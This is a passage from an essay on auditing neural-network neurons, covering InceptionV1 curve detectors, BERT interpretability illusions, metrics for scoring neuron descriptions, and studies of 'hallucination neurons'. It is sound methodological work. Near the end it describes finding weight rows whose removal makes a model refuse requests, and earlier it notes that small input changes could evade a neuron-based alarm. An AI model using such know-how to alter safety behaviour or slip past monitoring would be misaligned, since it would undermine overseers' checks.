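The researchers next tested 3b:379 on photographs from ImageNet, the dataset InceptionV1 was trained on. They recorded the neuron's weighted sum before the ReLU, because the ReLU would have hidden the difference between almost firing and being strongly inhibited. The sum averaged about −200. The neuron fired in only 11% of cases, and among those, higher activations were exponentially rarer.

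They then drew random images from every part of this range, since a neuron's top examples alone can be misleading. The strongest activations came from curves that looked like the visualization. Weak positive activations came from imperfect curves, such as those that were too flat or at slightly the wrong angle. Sums near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, and from some curves about 45 degrees off. The most negative sums came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's ideal orientation.

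One would expect this gradual change of P but not of Q. It also supports purity, because a second kind of object that caused moderate activations should have appeared in the middle of the range, although the sample could have missed a sufficiently rare one.

Random sampling doesn't solve the problem of the clocks, since a photograph of a clock contains numerals, hands and a rim, and a single activation does not reveal which of them mattered. To find out, the researchers used attribution, which divides the neuron's weighted sum among the neurons of the previous layer:

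sum = offset + Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron *i* in the previous layer, and wᵢ is the weight that connects it to 3b:379. Neuron *i* contributes wᵢaᵢ. Suppose that, at one position in the clock photograph, an early curve detector has an activation of 3 and a weight of 4, and a neuron that responds to numerals has an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.2. They contribute 12 and 1. Adding an offset of −5 gives 8, and nearly all of the positive contribution comes from the curve detector.

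A real neuron has too many such contributions to list, so the researchers used feature visualization again to turn them into a picture of what excited or inhibited the neuron. In the clock photographs and others, the pictures showed curves. This is good evidence against a spurious correlation, with two qualifications. The method assumes that the contributions add up, but Olah and colleagues note that their weight diagrams ignore a ReLU between the two layers. The conclusion also depends on having correctly identified the neurons of the previous layer, which the researchers did with much the same tools.

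### Labelling 800 images by hand

Anyone who looks at images already sorted by activation may see the pattern they expect. To avoid this, Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, labelled more than 800 images without knowing how strongly each had activated 3b:379. The images came in equal numbers from each band of the activation range. He used four labels: a curve at the neuron's orientation, an imperfect curve, an unrelated image, and a curve pointing more than 45 degrees away.

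The neuron's activation separated the labels well, but many images that activated it were labeled "unrelated". Attribution often revealed a faint curve in these images that Cammarata had missed, and the researchers suggested that the neuron detects curves better than a person in such cases. Cammarata also found faint curves hard to judge because staring at hundreds of curves causes after-images.

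That may well be right, but it weakens the test. The images were first labelled blind, but the researchers knew the activations when they reinterpreted them, and they looked for hidden curves only where the hypothesis had apparently failed. An auditor who explains away false alarms in this way could defend almost any description of a neuron. It would be safer to have a second person label the disputed images, mixed with others that did not activate the neuron, again without seeing the activations.

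### Rotated photographs and drawn shapes

To test the claim that the ten neurons form a family, the researchers rotated photographs that excite one curve detector. As the image turned, the first neuron's activation fell in a bell-shaped curve and the next neuron's rose. Detectors of any oriented shape would pass this test, so it is better evidence of how the ten neurons are related than of whether they detect curves.

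To test for curves specifically, the researchers drew their own, because photographs aren't labelled with the radius and angle of every curve and a drawing program can vary one property while holding everything else fixed. They varied orientation and curvature in small steps. Very simple drawings could excite the neurons by up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii. Changing the colours or filling in the shape made little difference, which supports the generality claim.

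The neurons respond partially to straight edges, which are equivalent to curves with an infinite radius. To test whether the neurons respond to anything at the right orientation, curved or not, the researchers used angles made of two straight lines. A neuron responded weakly when either line was tangent to its preferred curve, and more strongly when the two lines together approximated that curve. When the researchers rounded the corner in stages, the peak response rose at every stage, which shows that roundness itself matters. They could not test every possible shape, but considered angles the most informative alternative to try.

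Drawn shapes alone are not enough to identify what a neuron responds to. On synthetic curves, neuron 4a:406 in the following layer looked like a detector of upward-facing curves that also responded at two other angles. It seemed to have several functions only because "curve" was the wrong description, since photographs showed that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle.

### How the network builds a curve detector

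All the tests so far compare inputs with activations. The researchers could also trace how the network computes the activation, because they had already identified most of the neurons it depends on. The first layer contains Gabor filters, which detect short edges. Later layers combine these into detectors for lines and small early curves, which mixed3b combines into full curve detectors.

A mixed3b neuron has a 5 × 5 grid of weights for each neuron in the previous layer, with one weight for each nearby position. Olah and colleagues found that when the earlier neuron is a curve detector with the same orientation, the large positive weights are arranged in a curve. The mixed3b neuron therefore adds up evidence for small pieces of curve at successive points along a larger one. When the earlier detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the same path are negative.

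A simplified example shows how this produces the behaviour seen in the tests. Suppose a neuron has five positions along its arc, with a weight of 2 for matching early detectors, −2 for opposite ones, and an offset of −4. The early detectors have an activation of 1 for a clear piece of curve.

| Input | Weighted sum | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Complete arc | 5 × 2 − 4 = 6 | 6 |
| Arc covering three positions | 3 × 2 − 4 = 2 | 2 |
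| Straight edge that activates three matching detectors at 0.75 | 3 × 0.75 × 2 − 4 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Complete arc in the opposite orientation | 5 × (−2) − 4 = −14 | 0 |

The weak response to a straight edge needs no second mechanism, which is why the researchers did not count such responses against purity.

The weights of curve detectors also rotate with the orientation of the curve each one detects. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) compared four curve detectors oriented 90 degrees apart and found the same pattern of weights in each, rotated by the corresponding angle. They chose these four because their weights were unusually clean. If the pattern holds for the rest of the family, an auditor who understands one detector already understands most of how the others work.

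To check their understanding, the researchers built a curve detector by hand. Olah's 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* describes a small Python program that filled in about 50,000 weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. The researchers chose these weights from their theory of the circuit rather than copying them from the trained network. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then presented synthetic curves to the handmade and trained neurons, which responded in about the same way across a range of radii and orientations.

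This is hard to do with a mistaken theory, because a program needs a definite number for every weight. A vague description such as "responds to curves" can pass many tests because it makes few precise predictions. The result shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to produce this pattern of responses, but not that the natural neuron does nothing else. The comparison used drawn curves, so it could not reveal a rare second cause of firing that occurs only in photographs. The handmade version was also less robust to colour and texture, so it lacked some of the natural circuit. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause in the original weights, but there were many small weights they did not understand.

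### Reading the results as an alarm

Suppose an auditor uses 3b:379 to flag every curve near the neuron's preferred orientation in a set of photographs. (The other nine neurons cover other angles.) Judging by the hand labels, nearly every flag would be correct at a high threshold. But the neuron fires in only 11% of cases, and strong activations are a tiny fraction of those. At a threshold just above zero, the auditor would flag all 11%, including the weak activations, of which only a small share are clear curves.

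It is harder to tell how many curves the neuron misses. When the researchers weighted their labels by how often each level of activation occurs, most of the images labelled as curves were ones where the neuron fired weakly or not at all. Taken at face value, this means that an alarm with a high threshold would have low recall, missing most curves. The researchers decided against publishing a precision-recall curve, which plots the share of flags that are correct against recall. They argued that recall would depend mainly on the huge number of cases without a strong activation, where even a few labelling errors could dominate the result.

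For example, suppose the neuron fires strongly at 1,000 of a million positions, and 950 of these are curves. If the labeller marks 1% of the other 999,000 positions as curves, that adds 9,990, and recall is 950 / (950 + 9,990), or about 9%. But if nine out of ten of those 9,990 labels are mistakes, only 999 are real curves, and the correct recall is 950 / (950 + 999), or about 49%. Mislabelling less than 1% of the positions would have lowered measured recall from 49% to 9%.

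The researchers had a good reason to leave the curve out, but an auditor needs to know recall. Measuring it requires labeling many more cases in which the neuron activates weakly or not at all, and having several people label them. Without that work, an auditor can treat a strong activation of 3b:379 as good evidence of a curve but can't conclude much when the neuron doesn't activate strongly.

Instead of recall, the researchers reported how much each label contributed to the neuron's average activation, or expected value. Each level of activation contributes its size multiplied by how often it occurs. For example, a neuron might be silent at 89 positions out of 100, have an activation of 10 at ten positions and an activation of 100 at one. Its activations add up to 200, and the strongest one supplies half. Curves and imperfect curves contributed 55% of the expected value of 3b:379. The researchers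 attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire.

This is a sensible way to estimate what the neuron passes on to later layers, since they receive its activation multiplied by a weight. It is the wrong measure for an alarm, because a flag just above the threshold takes the auditor as much time to check as one far above it. In the example, a threshold of 5 would produce eleven flags, and only one would come from the position that supplies half of the expected value.

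The synthetic curves also showed that changes in orientation or curvature too small for a person to notice could move the activation by several standard deviations. If the alarm's threshold is 10 standard deviations above the average and a curve reaches 12, a barely visible change that lowers the activation by 3 would switch the alarm off. The researchers varied only these two properties and expected changes to arbitrary pixels to be worse. They saw similar fragility as early as the second layer, so the problem is not specific to curve detectors. This fragility may matter more than average accuracy if someone has a motive to evade the alarm.

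### The missing curve detectors

The claim that the ten neurons form a family covering every orientation held only approximately. When the researchers plotted the neurons' responses around the full circle, they found two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. They attributed this partly to "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different orientations and help fill the gaps.

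Gorton later studied the same layer with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). InceptionV1 splits this layer into parallel branches that use patches of different sizes from the previous layer, and most of the curve detectors are in the 5 × 5 branch. Gorton trained an SAE with eight times as many latents as that branch has neurons, then tested it on synthetic curves like those in the original study. Some latents closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at orientations for which there was no neuron.

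The network therefore did carry information about those curves, spread over several neurons that an auditor would not have called curve detectors. In the 2020 talk, Olah asked whether some features might go unnoticed because they are always small parts of many neurons. These latents look like an example. An alarm on all ten known curve detectors would respond poorly to curves in the gaps, and studying those ten more closely would not by itself have shown where the missing information was.

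Gorton also examined a double curve neuron, mixed3b/n/359. The SAE split it mainly into three latents, one for each of the two orientations and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third latent was a failure of the SAE, and trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty on activity, which forces an SAE to use fewer latents at a time. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the latent that responded to both orientations fell, while the maximum activations of the two single-orientation latents grew. This fits the idea that the neuron carries two separate features in superposition, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem because the penalty itself influences how an SAE divides activity among latents.

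Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples without measuring how typical they are. In a later experiment with an SAE covering all the branches at once, even the most concentrated latent had only about 80% of its positive weight on neurons in the 5 × 5 branch. Curve latents were among the most concentrated. An auditor who trains an SAE on one part of a layer to save compute can thus miss features for the same reason as an auditor who looks at single neurons.

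Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that InceptionV1 has no natural number of curve detectors. As a curve rotates through a full circle, the activations it causes trace a closed loop through the space of possible activations. The paper calls this loop a manifold, a smooth shape in which nearby points stand for similar curves. Each neuron and each SAE latent responds to one stretch of the loop.

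They tested this with a different kind of learned dictionary, in which each entry is a block of up to 16 directions instead of a single direction. One block was active for every orientation and reconstructed the whole loop. They then broke the loop into harmonics, which are waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on as the curve turns through 360 degrees. The first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. Random noise of matching strength put only 0.04% into each of the second and third harmonics, so those two were not artefacts of the method.

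The higher harmonics help to explain how a neuron can respond to a narrow range of angles. Let θ be the angle between the curve and the neuron's ideal orientation. A neuron that read only the first harmonic would have an activation proportional to cos θ, which is still at half its maximum when the curve is 60 degrees off. A neuron that read the first three equally would compute

cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ

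which is 3 at 0 degrees but 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = −1 at 60 degrees, so a ReLU would silence it. Changing the ideal orientation moves the peak to any other angle. The network could have ten such neurons or thirty, and an SAE with more latents could cut the loop into thinner slices, without any change to the loop itself.

For detecting curves at any angle, the size of the block's activity is a more natural signal than ten separate thresholds. But the block, like an SAE latent, is not part of the model under audit. Fel and colleagues also designed their method assuming that such manifolds exist, so its success with curves doesn't mean that every feature has this form.

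### Months of work on ten neurons

The Circuits researchers expected to spend a week on the curve detectors and spent months. Assuming three months for ten neurons gives a too pessimistic estimate of more than 11,000 years for the nearly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Much of the researchers' time went into inventing methods, and the ten neurons were rotated copies of one neuron, so they didn't each have to be worked out separately. The researchers also said they understood the basics at first glance, from feature visualizations and example images that take seconds to call up. In Olah's 2020 talk, the group counted about 30% of InceptionV1's neurons as quite well understood.

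A quick look was enough to name 3b:379 correctly, and an auditor can reasonably sort a shortlist this way. The months of work ruled out the rival explanations, but did not measure the neuron's recall or how much the network's classifications depend on it. Olah and colleagues found that later neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use the curve detectors as expected, but those neurons also receive input from many others. Given Gorton's results, we can no longer claim that only the ten neurons carry information about curves.

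Curves are also unusually easy to study. A program can draw thousands of them with exact angles and radii, and a person can usually tell at a glance whether a drawing contains one. An auditor who suspects that a neuron responds to deception has no such program, and people may disagree about whether a given answer is deceptive. The neuron would probably also be many layers from the input, so tracing its calculation back to the text would require identifying far more neurons than tracing the five-layer curve circuit did.

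## Checking a neuron on new data and with a second selection method

Most neurons in a language model will get far less study than the curve detectors did. An auditor will read the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and write down what they have in common. The description may change if the auditor uses other texts, and a search for neurons may turn up different ones if the auditor ranks them by another method.

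### Descriptions that change with the dataset

BERT is a transformer that can represent a whole sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the meaning of single numbers in this vector, which they called neurons. They first tested questions from the website Quora, and those that gave neuron 221 its highest values asked what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears mean. But in passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, the top sentences described people taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Anyone who saw only one of these lists would probably be confident about what the neuron does.

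To find out how common this is, the researchers ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from Quora, novels and two separate collections of Wikipedia text. They chose neurons at random and took the ten sentences in a dataset that activated each one most. Two people looked at each set of ten and noted any pattern. These two knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were the top sentences or a random sample.

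Both people found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences and in only 14% of the random samples, so most of the patterns were real. But the patterns depended on the dataset. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets, whereas a neuron with a single meaning should have one.

The researchers also tried random directions in place of neurons, and both people found a pattern in 82% of those sets. This is less surprising given that the study's "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's final-layer output, not MLP neurons, and the architecture gives little reason to expect such coordinates to be meaningful. The figure of 2.5 patterns may therefore be too high for MLP neurons, but an auditor could make the same mistake with any unit described from the top examples in one dataset.

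### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

To see how the illusion can arise, suppose the vectors have only two coordinates. On Quora, questions about songs lie near (3, 5) and all other questions near (1, 4). On Wikipedia, sentences with dates lie near (3, −5) and all others near (1, −4). If we sort each dataset by the first coordinate, songs rank highest on Quora and dates on Wikipedia, both with values near 3. They rank highest only because their clusters lie furthest in that direction, not because the coordinate represents songs or dates.

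BERT's vectors seem to have both properties this example needs. Since a simple linear classifier could usually tell which dataset a sentence came from, the datasets occupy different regions. Sentences with similar meanings also lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Some of the patterns may also have been imaginary, since one annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6.

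Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model could represent a concept:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. Whatever sentence one starts from, moving in that direction leads to more sentences with the concept.
- A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie.
- A local concept has no direction. Sentences about mathematics might form a cluster, for example, without becoming steadily more common along any line.

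To look for directions, the researchers sorted each dataset's sentences by a neuron's activation, split them into five equal groups, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Five groups can be ordered by word frequency in 120 ways, and only two of those are steady, so a steady trend would appear by chance in 1.7% of cases. Within a single dataset, 23–30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, and 1.9% showed one in all four datasets. That 1.9% is still far more than chance would produce, so some global directions exist. But a trend an auditor finds in one dataset will usually not hold in all of the other three.

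Top examples are a poor way to tell these cases apart, partly because the same odd sentences keep appearing in them. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. Leaving out such outliers did not make the illusion go away, however. It is safer to sample the whole range of activations, as the Circuits researchers did, and to use several datasets, at least one of which should resemble the text the model will handle in use.

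Resampling is an easier check, but it tests whether a label depends on a handful of examples, not whether it holds on new data. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) drew 100 random resamples of a set of images, ran an automatic labelling method on each, and reported a set of labels that covered at least 95 of the 100 results. Every resample comes from the same dataset, so BERT's neuron 221 would probably look like a song neuron in nearly every resample of Quora.

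### Scores that miss a wrong description

An auditor who has several candidate descriptions needs a score to compare them, and some popular scores are misleading. OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and scored each one by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activity from it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) retested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8 out of 1. It used the F1 score, which is

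F1 = 2 × (texts that fit the description and activate the neuron) / (texts that fit + texts that activate)

A perfect description has an F1 of 1. These descriptions averaged only 0.56 in the hardest setting. In the easiest setting they reached 0.73, but descriptions paired with random neurons reached 0.69.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) explains how this can happen with an example. A neuron is tested on six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and is active only on the three pets.

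| Description | Share of activating pictures that fit | Share of fitting pictures that activate | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The most common check of a description is to show people the strongest examples and ask whether it fits them. This measures only the first column, where the broader "animal" scores as well as "pet". The second column has the opposite fault, since the narrower "dog" and "cat" get perfect scores. Only the last column distinguishes the right description from the others.

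They turned this into two tests that can be run on any score. The Missing Labels Test starts from the correct labels for a neuron's concept and deletes half of them at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds as many wrong labels as there were correct ones, which imitates a description that is too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. To pass, a score had to drop by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. This standard is very lenient, but 13 of the 18 scores did not clearly meet it. The five that passed were F1, intersection over union, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve).

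AUROC was among those that failed. Most of the failures have the same cause, which is that the score is dominated by the huge number of inputs where the concept is absent and the neuron silent. Suppose a neuron is active on exactly 20 of 10,000 texts, and these are the only ones that contain a lie. The AUROC for "lies" is 1. Now take the narrower description "lies about money", which fits only ten of the 20. AUROC compares each of these ten with the other 9,990 texts. The neuron's activity is higher than on 9,980 of them and equal on the ten that contain other lies. Ties count as half, so

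AUROC = (9,980 + 5) / 9,990 = 0.9995

By this measure the narrow description looks almost perfect, even though half of the neuron's activations are unrelated to money. The description's F1 is 2 × 10 / (10 + 20), or about 0.67. The same weakness in the measure may help explain the misleadingly high AUROCs that Shabalin and Piotrowski found for two-word phrases.

OpenAI scored the GPT-4 descriptions by correlation, which normally passes both tests. But to save labour, OpenAI computed the correlation on a mix of top examples and random ones, and with that mix it fails the Extra Labels Test. If one text in 1,000 contains the concept, doubling the labels adds a wrong label to about one text in 1,000. A sample of 25 random texts then has only a 2.5% chance of including any wrong labels, so the score usually stays the same.

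Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on neurons whose function is known, such as the output neurons of a classifier. Ordinary correlation was best at ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Scoring on the mix of top and random examples did much worse, as did scoring on top examples alone.

Rare concepts also require a lot of data. Yan and colleagues derived a limit on how far a measured score can be from its true value. Suppose an auditor compares *k* candidate descriptions on *n* inputs, and a share *ρ* of the inputs contain the concept. With a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, every measured AUROC is within

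√( ln(2*k*/*δ*) / (2*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)*n*) )

of the true one. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 inputs and *δ* = 0.05, the limit is 0.05 if half of the inputs contain the concept. If only one in 1,000 does, it is 0.73, which rules out almost nothing. This is a worst case, and typical errors will be smaller. The formula also assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the old ones, which was not true when Bolukbasi and colleagues moved from Quora to Wikipedia.

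### How sparse regression found "hallucination neurons"

A description can be right and the auditor may still have picked one of many neurons that would have served as well. The best-studied example is a search for neurons that predict hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that fewer than one neuron in 1,000 is enough to predict them. (This group is at Tsinghua University and is not the OpenAI group that trained weight-sparse models.)

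They asked each model trivia questions from a dataset called TriviaQA, ten times each, and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without admitting ignorance. They then measured how much each MLP neuron contributed to its block's output:

contribution = length of the vector the neuron adds / length of the block's whole output

The toy neuron in the first section added (0, 3, −1) to the stream, a vector with a length of about 3.2. If the whole block had added a vector of length 32, the neuron's contribution would be 3.2/32, or about 0.1. The researchers averaged this ratio over the words that stated the answer, and separately over the rest of the response.

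Next they trained a logistic regression, a kind of linear probe, to recognize the answer words of false responses. The negative examples were the answer words of correct responses and the remaining words of both kinds, so that the classifier could not succeed just by recognizing answers. Training minimized

prediction error + *λ* × Σⱼ |*θ*ⱼ|

where *θ*ⱼ is the weight of neuron *j*. The second term is called an L1 penalty, and a regression that uses it is called a lasso. It makes most weights exactly zero. The neurons that kept a positive weight are the "H-Neurons". The constant *λ* controls how many survive, and the researchers set it to get a high accuracy on held-out data while also keeping the model good at TriviaQA when they suppressed the chosen neurons.

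For comparison, they trained classifiers on equally many random neurons. They tested both kinds of classifier on single responses to new TriviaQA questions, general questions that people had typed into a search engine (NQ-Open), biomedical questions (BioASQ), and questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up medicine. Half the responses in each test were hallucinations, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy in per cent, first for H-Neurons and then for random neurons.

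| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
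| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

H-Neurons did better than random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons, often by more than ten points. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, where they did worse than both random neurons and guessing. Gao and colleagues nevertheless write that H-Neurons did better in every setting. An auditor who had tested this detector only on real questions would have had no warning that it fails on invented entities in this model.

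These results support a detection claim, and a fairly general one for most of the models. They don't support a localization claim, because a classifier might have done equally well with other neurons. For Mistral-7B, a classifier using randomly chosen neurons reached 80.9% on invented entities.

### Why a sparse penalty makes arbitrary choices

Suppose that neurons A and B nearly always rise and fall together. On hallucinations in the training data, A has an activity of 1 and B has 0.98, and their weighted sum in the classifier must reach 4. Putting a weight of 4 on A and none on B gives an L1 penalty of 4. Using only B would raise the penalty to about 4.08, and any mixture would fall in between. The penalty is therefore smallest when all the weight is on A. If a slightly different sample of questions had put B at 1 and A at 0.98, the classifier would have used only B.

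An L2 penalty, which is the sum of the squared weights, has the opposite effect. Using only A gives a penalty of 4² = 16, while weights of about 2.04 and 2.00 give roughly 8.2, so the regression weights the two neurons almost equally. *lassopack* (2019), which describes software for such regressions, notes that L1 typically keeps one variable from each correlated group, while L2 gives the whole group similar weights. *Random lasso* (2011) points out that L1 should then pick different members of a group in different samples from the same source, and proposes collecting the variables picked across many samples.

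The classifier still detects hallucinations just as well, because A and B carry nearly the same information. But the auditor has no good reason to name neuron A instead of neuron B, or to expect B to be inactive when A is.

### Five diagnostics for a selected neuron

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the H-Neurons search and tested whether its selection of neurons was arbitrary in this way. They used Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 MLP neurons, and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it, with 2,000 questions from each of TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open.

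The detection result replicated. The Gemma classifiers, which used four to nine neurons, had an AUROC of 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.811 on TriviaQA, but only 0.628 on NQ-Open. MedGemma was slightly worse on all three. Cavus and colleagues state that their gaps exceed the original ones on BioASQ and TriviaQA, but the gaps are measured differently. One is AUROC minus 0.5, and the other is the difference in accuracy between H-Neurons and random neurons. Cavus and colleagues also counted refusals as wrong answers, whereas Gao and colleagues excluded them, so some of what the new classifiers detect may be a model declining to answer.

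The researchers then applied five diagnostics, each with a threshold that they describe as a rule of thumb.

**Correlation with unselected neurons.** For each selected neuron, they looked for the unselected neuron whose activity correlated most strongly with it, positively or negatively. They regard localization as doubtful if more than about 30% of the selected neurons have such a partner with a correlation above 0.7. In Gemma, 19 of 22 did: seven of ten on TriviaQA, all eight on BioASQ and all four on NQ-Open. (The TriviaQA figures come from a second run, which selected ten neurons; the first selected nine.) The same check would be worth running on randomly chosen neurons. If nearly every neuron in the model has a close partner, this result doesn't count against the H-Neurons in particular, though it would still mean that the selection was not unique.

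**Stability under resampling.** They refitted the classifier on five bootstrap samples, each drawn at random from the training data, with repeats allowed, and as large as the original. They compared the selected sets of neurons by Jaccard similarity (intersection over union). The averages were 0.47 on TriviaQA, 0.69 on BioASQ and 0.45 on NQ-Open, all below the threshold of 0.7. Two sets of ten neurons with a similarity of 0.47 share about six. New questions would probably lead to even less agreement, because the bootstrap samples have many examples in common.

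**Agreement between two penalties.** A second selection came from refitting the classifier with an L2 penalty and taking the neurons with the largest weights, as many as L1 had selected. The criterion for agreement was that this selection include at least half of the L1 neurons. It included one of ten on TriviaQA, two of eight on BioASQ and none of four on NQ-Open. Such low overlap would be expected if L1 had picked single neurons from correlated groups. An auditor who had used L2 instead would be watching almost entirely different neurons.

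**Comparison with random neurons from the same layers.** Ablating the selected H-Neurons by multiplying their activity by zero lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%. Doing the same to equally many random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The two results differ by one point, or five questions in 500.

Cavus and colleagues take the drop of 2.4 points as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, because it was statistically significant. But the test they report compares the model without H-Neurons to the untouched model, not to one without the random neurons. In MedGemma, removing the H-Neurons lowered accuracy on BioASQ by 0.9 points, while removing random neurons raised it by 1.8. Also, if the H-Neurons caused hallucinations, removing them should have made the answers more accurate, but it made them slightly less accurate in both models.

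*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* describes a more extreme case with SAE latents. On questions about things the model knew, ablating 200 selected latents raised wrong answers from 62% to 77% and cut correct ones from 8% to zero. The ablation had a much larger effect than ablating 200 random latents, which had looked like evidence that the selected latents helped the model judge when to refuse. An intervention can easily have a larger effect than a random control by doing more damage, so an auditor has to check what changed as well as how much.

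Running the whole search separately on each dataset selected ten neurons in Gemma for TriviaQA and eight for BioASQ. Four neurons were in both sets, out of 14 different neurons in total, so the Jaccard similarity is 4/14, or about 0.29. The TriviaQA and NQ-Open sets had one neuron in common, and the BioASQ and NQ-Open sets had none.

Four shared neurons are far more than chance would produce. Picking ten neurons and then eight at random from 348,160 would give an expected overlap of 10 × 8 / 348,160, or about 0.0002. Three of the TriviaQA neurons were also in MedGemma's selection for BioASQ. One of them, neuron 4146 in layer 16, was in Gemma's selection for BioASQ too, which makes it the best candidate for a neuron with a lasting connection to hallucination. Cavus and colleagues did not ablate it on its own, so nobody knows yet whether it matters more than the neurons it correlates with.

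They also tested each Gemma classifier on the datasets it was not trained on. The NQ-Open classifier reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, even though none of the neurons selected for NQ-Open were also selected for BioASQ. Several different sets of neurons must therefore carry signs of hallucination. However, the classifier's balanced accuracy on BioASQ (the average of its accuracy on hallucinations and on correct answers) was just 0.54, and guessing would give 0.5. The classifier ranked the responses well, but its threshold was wrong for the new dataset.

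Cavus and colleagues conclude that the search finds neurons that predict hallucinations, but that other neurons predict them too. That seems right for these two closely related models, because the detection result replicated but the localization result did not. I am more cautious than they are about the causal effect.

### Random neurons that do just as well

If the signal is spread over many correlated neurons, a large enough random sample should contain it. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Readable but Not Controllable*, using medical questions with three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded one layer's MLP neurons just before the model began its answer and trained classifiers on varying numbers of them. Choosing the neurons with the best individual AUROC helped when the classifier used fewer than about 50. With about 300, random neurons did as well as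 selected ones. In Llama, 500 random neurons gave an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.863 for the best classifier and 0.815 for one that used the whole layer.

Gao and colleagues selected about nine neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and compared them with the same number of random ones. With so few neurons, it matters a lot which ones are used. The comparison shows that these nine are more informative than most, but an auditor could have built a detector without them, using a few hundred others.

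Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested the neurons on a wider range of subjects. They trained classifiers on six kinds of task, including law, finance, moral judgement and computer code, in five models. The mean AUROC was 0.783 on the kind of task a classifier was trained on and 0.563 on the others. Some classifiers did worse than chance on other tasks. One trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral questions, which means it usually gave higher scores to correct answers than to wrong ones. Transfer was much better in the other two studies, perhaps because their datasets all consist of factual questions. Vaddi and Vaddi counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, including a misjudged moral dilemma or a missed security flaw, and there is no strong reason to expect one signal for all of these. When they set the selected neurons to zero, the rate of wrong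 answers changed by less than 0.2 percentage points.

The problem remains even if an auditor avoids L1 penalties. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of ranking the rows of a model's weight matrices. (In the MLP block's first matrix, a row holds one neuron's input weights.) Two of the methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients, estimate how much each row contributes to the output. The paper used both to find rows whose removal would make a model refuse requests involving hate or crime. The two methods chose largely different rows, but removing either set had the intended effect, while removing random rows from the same layers did not. Both sets therefore affected refusal in a way that random rows did not, but neither was the only place where refusal is determined.

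Their results also show that a selection can stay the same across resamples and still be wrong. They ranked the rows of Llama-3.1-8B by average activity, first on eight texts and then on 128, and the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.994). But when they removed the 30% of rows ranked least important, the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose to about 140,000. It was 98 when integrated gradients chose the rows, although that method's rankings had been less stable. Average activity is easy to measure consistently but has little to do with importance. A selection that changes with every resample is still a reason to doubt a localization claim.

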